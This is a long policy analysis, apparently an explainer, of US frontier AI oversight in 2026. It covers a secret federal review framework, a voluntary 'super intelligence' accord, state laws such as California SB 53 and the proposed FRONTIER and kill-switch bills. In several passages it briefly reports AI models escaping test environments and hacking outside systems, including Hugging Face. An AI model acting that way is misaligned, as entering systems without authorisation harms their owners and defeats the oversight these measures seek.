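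Pressure to release it came from several sides. On August 3 five Democratic senators, among them Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They argued mainly on commercial grounds that if American models can disappear because of a "black-box" process, customers may protect themselves by adopting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The senators were using Trump's own worry about China to ask for clear rules. They also wanted a framework in statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

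In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The White House did not reply when CBS News asked about it that month. In early October two Democratic senators demanded to know how much influence the industry had had, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). The order told officials to design the framework with developers, so some influence was intended, but the public cannot see what the developers asked for or whether they got it.

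On October 13, Conner listed basic questions that were still unanswered: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may share its models with other governments. The last question could matter a good deal to the AI Security Institute in London, which also tests American models.

### Did any model go through the review?

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case. In early September, Sam Altman said the company had submitted the model for government review and called the process "productive".

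Altman's remark does not make clear which testing he meant. He went on to speak of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", whereas Trump's order gives the central role to the NSA. He may have meant the testing that CAISI already carried out under its own agreements, or both that and testing under the order. The remark also does not establish whether the NSA classed Astra as a covered frontier model, how many of the 30 days officials used, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

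Readers cannot infer from silence about any other model released between August and November whether officials tested it, because companies do not have to disclose whether they took part, as CBS News points out. If the hypothetical companies Alder and Birch both say nothing, a customer choosing between their products cannot tell which of them let officials test its model.

### The accord of September 29

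During the summer, several developers disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. OpenAI reported that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and entered outside systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other people's systems without authorisation, and Meta also disclosed an incident. These failures happened during the companies' internal testing, which the order's pre-release review hardly covers.

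On September 29 Trump and six executives signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises what companies that train and deploy frontier models promised to set up:

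1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
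4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

In some ways the accord goes further than the June order. It covers biological and chemical dangers, which the order leaves out, and it applies while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Its six signatories also include Meta, which had no testing agreement in May, though not Microsoft, which did. But the accord gives the government no access to models, so officials would depend on what the companies and their auditors chose to pass on.

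Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord contains no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so existing law might still reach a signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. A signatory that did little and said little would face much less risk.

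### Is self-policing enough?

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, and pointed out that companies innovate in safety and security as well as capabilities. This is a fair point about methods, because nobody has a settled way to test whether a model will try to leave its test environment, and a detailed federal standard written in September might have locked in a poor one.

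Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was reluctant to put "so much faith in self-policing" just after the hacking disclosures, because the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences when companies cut corners.

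Two weeks before the accord, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The coalition welcomed the companies' earlier voluntary commitments but wrote that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for mandatory independent audits against standards set by the government.

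The audits are the part of the accord that could add most, but also the part most open to the critics' objection. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or method, so each company can hire its own evaluator and largely decide what that evaluator examines. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply shared accounting rules, and investors can sue over false accounts. AI audits under the accord have neither safeguard. A good auditor could still find serious problems, but a company that wanted a lenient auditor could probably hire one.

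The signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps, WBOI reports, so the accord changes less at the more careful companies than at the others. Amodei signed it but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by November 28.

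The new term could confuse readers, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, while under the order it covers AI in general. The change places no duty on developers, and neither would a proposed definition. But a definition could matter later if Congress used it to decide which systems a binding law covers. Biden's compute threshold and the NSA's secret one show how important that choice is.

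### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the personnel director in charge of the Tech Force. David Sacks, who did much to soften the June order, takes part from outside the government.

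The White House released few details, but journalists obtained a charter. According to Hindustan Times, the group will study biological threats and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It has 120 days to report to Trump on these dangers, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

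Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trahan has a point about durability, since a president can dissolve a task force as easily as create one. But a task force is a reasonable way to gather advice, and the members of this one run agencies that already have legal powers over companies.

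Clayton expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models. Both bodies talk constantly with the firms they oversee, but the comparison also supports giving regulators legal powers, because Congress has authorized both to inspect and punish those firms. Banks answer their examiners' questions partly for that reason.

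### Deadlines for the accord

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories. The White House announced deadlines after the meeting (CNA, 2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors, and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their independent board committees meet to review compliance.

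Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check, which is a little odd. It may do no harm, since a good auditor could help write the standards. The board meeting is the weakest commitment, because a company that misses it can say that it tried.

Outsiders will know by the end of December whether each company has announced a process. Several of the signatories are publicly traded and publish information about their board committees, so investors should be able to see whether a suitable committee exists. It will be harder to learn who a company's auditor is, unless one of them discloses it. None of the accord's four steps requires anyone to publish the standards, the auditor's findings or the board's response to them.

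The best test of the controls would be whether models stop breaking into other people's systems. But the public learned of the summer's incidents largely because the developers disclosed them, and the accord does not require them to disclose future ones. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that the controls work or that companies are disclosing less. According to the reported charter, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would help officials, though not necessarily the public, tell which explanation is correct.

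## When voluntary orders lead to binding law

The companies that signed the September accord accepted that its steps might one day become law. The closest precedent is a voluntary cybersecurity scheme for critical infrastructure, which Barack Obama started by executive order in 2013. Pipeline companies faced binding duties only in 2021, after a major attack, and the agency that imposed them used powers it had held for twenty years.

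### From the 2013 order to the pipeline directives

In 2012, Congress failed to pass a law to protect power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure from hackers. The sponsors of the main Senate bill replaced mandatory standards with voluntary ones to win votes, but opponents still blocked the bill twice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014), the White House issued *Executive Order 13636* (2013) to address the problem in the absence of a law. In the order, President Obama called the threat "one of the most serious national security challenges we must confront".

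Obama told NIST to write a cybersecurity framework, which it published in February 2014. As Pillitteri explains in *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Addresses Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the framework was voluntary and drew on existing industry standards. Companies could follow as much of it as they liked. The framework sorted a company's security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering.

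The order also allowed for stronger measures. Agencies that already regulated infrastructure had to judge whether their rules were good enough in light of the framework and propose action if they were not. In May 2014, the White House reported that existing rules and voluntary cooperation were sufficient. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees pipeline security, was one of the agencies behind that conclusion.

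In the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, Congress made frameworks like this one part of NIST's permanent work but kept them voluntary. The act also barred regulators from using information that companies gave NIST for the frameworks to regulate those companies. In May 2017, Trump issued an executive order that made the framework compulsory for federal agencies.

The federal government imposed binding cybersecurity rules on pipelines after criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The company carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, and it shut its pipeline for several days. About three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered major pipeline companies to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, and compare their practices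 with TSA guidelines that had until then been voluntary. In July, it ordered specific protections against ransomware. Companies complained that the July directive was too rigid, and TSA loosened it a year later.

Voluntary guidelines probably helped TSA act quickly by giving it a text to start from. But TSA could act without Congress only because a 2001 transport security statute let it issue emergency directives. No agency has comparable power over the safety of AI models. If a model caused a disaster on the scale of Colonial tomorrow, officials would probably have to use export controls again or ask Congress to pass a law.

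### Who used the framework?

GAO tried for years to find out how many companies had adopted the framework. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, officials told its auditors in 2018 that the framework's voluntary nature was one obstacle to collecting this information. A trade association and several universities had also tried, but none could produce a figure for a whole sector.

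The 2014 act required GAO to keep reviewing adoption of the framework. For a review in 2020, GAO interviewed 12 organisations in six sectors, which is enough to learn how some organisations use the framework but not how many do. By 2022, eight years after NIST published the framework, agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. They had taken first steps in four, and GAO found that they had done nothing in the other nine.

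The Environmental Protection Agency found a 32 percent increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities, according to GAO. But the country has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and those that let a federal agency check their security may well be more careful than the rest. The framework may have done a lot of good, but the government could not show that it had.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so participants in Trump's 2026 framework would be much easier to count if they had to identify themselves.

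### How a voluntary standard becomes a duty

Congress can write a voluntary standard into a statute, and an agency with the right powers can copy it into a rule. The government can also put it into contracts. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information, for example, must follow a NIST security standard that is voluntary for other companies. Private insurers can have a similar effect by charging more or refusing cover when a company does not follow accepted practice.

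Courts can also give voluntary standards legal force. A company that injures someone through carelessness may have to pay damages, and judges and juries often look at published standards to decide what reasonable care requires. They can require precautions that most of an industry doesn't take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radio receivers, although few tugs carried them. Ohio has tied reasonable care to the NIST framework by statute. Since 2018, the state has given companies that reasonably conform to the framework, or to certain other standards, a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

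The 2026 framework cannot become binding by most of these routes while it stays unpublished. An agency cannot take meaningful public comments on a rule whose contents are secret. A jury cannot compare a developer's conduct with a document it may not see, and an insurer can ask whether a developer took part but not whether it met the terms. Congress could review the framework in private but would have to publish any duties it put into a statute.

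Contracts are the exception, because a department can show the framework to a developer in confidence and make compliance a condition of selling to the government. In the spring, officials considered tying review to contracts, and the no-licensing clause would not stop them from returning to the idea.

California's frontier law requires large developers to explain how they take account of national standards and accepted industry practice, and the main federal bill would do the same. If officials published their framework, developers might have to address it under the California law, and under the federal bill if it passed, even though the June order does not require them to.

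### The statutes that already bind developers

A developer that declines the federal review still has legal duties elsewhere. Three states have enacted laws on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
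| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Civil action by the state attorney general | Signed on July 6, 2026; most duties begin on January 1, 2028 |
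| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Document models and summarise training data; for the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California's law focuses on catastrophic risks. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises these as foreseeable ways a model could kill or seriously injure about 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and a model escaping human control.

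*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes an approach in which the state lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish those practices and lets officials check their claims. The report presents this as a way to avoid legislating too early or too late, because compulsory disclosure gives lawmakers evidence in the meantime.

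The first big test of California's AI safety law exposed a gap. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI later asked the state to widen the law (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18, California published recommendations that include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to Varona (2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

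Illinois went further than California by becoming the first state to require yearly outside audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that both safety advocates and parts of the industry supported the law. Under it, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger.

Birch, the hypothetical developer that refused the federal review, could still have duties under these state laws. If it earned more than $500 million a year and operated in California, it would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report when it released its model. It would not have to let state officials test the model or wait for anyone's approval. The June order, by contrast, seeks access to models but does not call for disclosure.

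### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump had tried to get rid of state AI laws before he signed the June order. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge them. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to the federal broadband money left in a large grant programme after states have paid for new networks.

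An executive order cannot override a state statute on its own. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties precedence over conflicting state law. An agency rule can also override state law if Congress gave the agency power to make it. In *Medellín v. Texas*, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum that would have made Texas courts set aside a state limit on repeated challenges to a conviction.

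This is why the December order relies on lawsuits and a funding condition. In court, the task force has to argue that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue that a state law places too great a burden on interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork from farms in other states. The funding condition is also open to challenge because Congress controls federal spending, as the Ninth Circuit held in the sanctuary-cities case.

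Congress has not helped Trump either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A challenger could cite this vote to argue that the president is acting against the will of Congress, which is Justice Jackson's third category, though one chamber's vote on one bill is not a law.

So far, the results are mostly political. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the state had already delayed its start.

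In Utah, a White House letter was enough to stop a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. In the letter, sent in February, the White House told a leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator by 39 points in the Republican primary and plans to bring the bill back.

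New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws anyway. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. A policy statement would not bind the courts, so settling the question would probably require a lawsuit. By the end of November, no court had overridden a state AI law as a result of the order's campaign.

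The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which amounts to accepting that the order cannot set one alone.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would sort companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers.

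| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessments of risk |

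The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Unlike California's law, the bill treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably count.

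The outside assessors would need a federal licence and would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. This addresses one objection to the September accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor and method. But a developer would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a lenient assessor could excuse a large risk by assuming very large benefits.

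The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, also lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it would spare developers of ordinary models as those models grow. But if a company learned to train a dangerous model with computation below the threshold, only Congress could bring it under the law.

The emergency power would matter most to a developer in Anthropic's position. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to explain the order, state what would end it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The developer could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

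Howard Lutnick's June letter came with no explanation, hearing or conditions for lifting it. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still impose some export controls by giving a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the model.

### Kill switches and broader bills

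On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and the homeland security secretary could order them to use it. Fines would be $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that developers would also have to report incidents and that the government would get a graduated plan for responding to them. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual technology revenue and models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to 24tv.ua's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*.

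Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was unlikely to stop a hack by such means and that companies might treat the federal minimum as all they had to do. The first objection has some force. A company that runs its models on servers it controls can often switch them off already, as Anthropic did with two models for every user in June, without any law on kill switches. A switch also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, so the bill's incident reports might be more useful than the switch.

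Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a separate bill that would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16, he asked the Senate to pass it without a vote. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

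Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, with a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want people to be able to sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

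### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it records no action in the weeks that followed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

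Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, its supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

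Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee mainly responsible for the FRONTIER Act (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lieu plans to push his own bill again. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law as a state senator, will join them in the House.

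The main change to the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's November 19 outline would let stricter state laws stand and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

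Technology companies wanted a single national standard instead. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and argues that one standard would be cheaper to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, said at a December 1 debate that conflicting rules fall hardest on small businesses. This is a fair concern about AI laws in general but a weak one about frontier safety, where three similar state laws cover only a handful of very large companies.

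On November 22, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope, while states keep their authority over how people and businesses use AI (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Catastrophic risk would fall to the federal government under this proposal, so governors of both parties might accept a federal frontier law if it left their other powers alone.

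Even if Congress passed a bill quickly, developers would not have to comply immediately. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year from enactment to publish their safety frameworks, so if it were signed in the spring of 2027, the first compulsory frameworks would be due in the spring of 2028.

### Do voluntary orders help or delay legislation?

One view is that a voluntary order makes later legislation easier, because officials find out what they can test, companies get used to the process, and legislators can copy what worked. Biden's order offers some support for this. Trump revoked the order and the Commerce Department never finished its rules, but the order's threshold of 10^26 operations now appears in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, in Fiefia's bill and in the FRONTIER Act. However, that threshold was public and came with a binding duty, so it is better evidence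 for publishing definitions than for keeping a scheme voluntary.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for a different first step, compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Unlike a voluntary review, a transparency law also produces evidence about developers that would never volunteer it.

The opposing view is that a voluntary order reduces the pressure for binding law by letting politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. The 2013 order fits this fairly well. Agencies decided within 15 months that they needed no new rules, Congress wrote the voluntary approach into statute, and pipeline operators had no binding cybersecurity duties until the Colonial attack. But Congress had also failed to act before Obama signed the order, and it might have kept failing without it.

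There is little sign that the June 2026 order had this effect. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft behind the FRONTIER Act two days after Trump signed the order, and more bills followed through the summer and fall. OpenAI's disclosure in July seems to have mattered far more. Lieu and Moran responded to it with their bill, and Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when she backed the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). When Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he argued that Congress did not understand the technology well enough, a problem that a successful voluntary review should help with.

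The review has so far been of little use for that purpose because the administration has kept the framework secret. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but state legislators, who have passed all the American frontier AI laws, usually cannot. They are deciding what to require of developers without knowing what the federal government tests for or what it has found.
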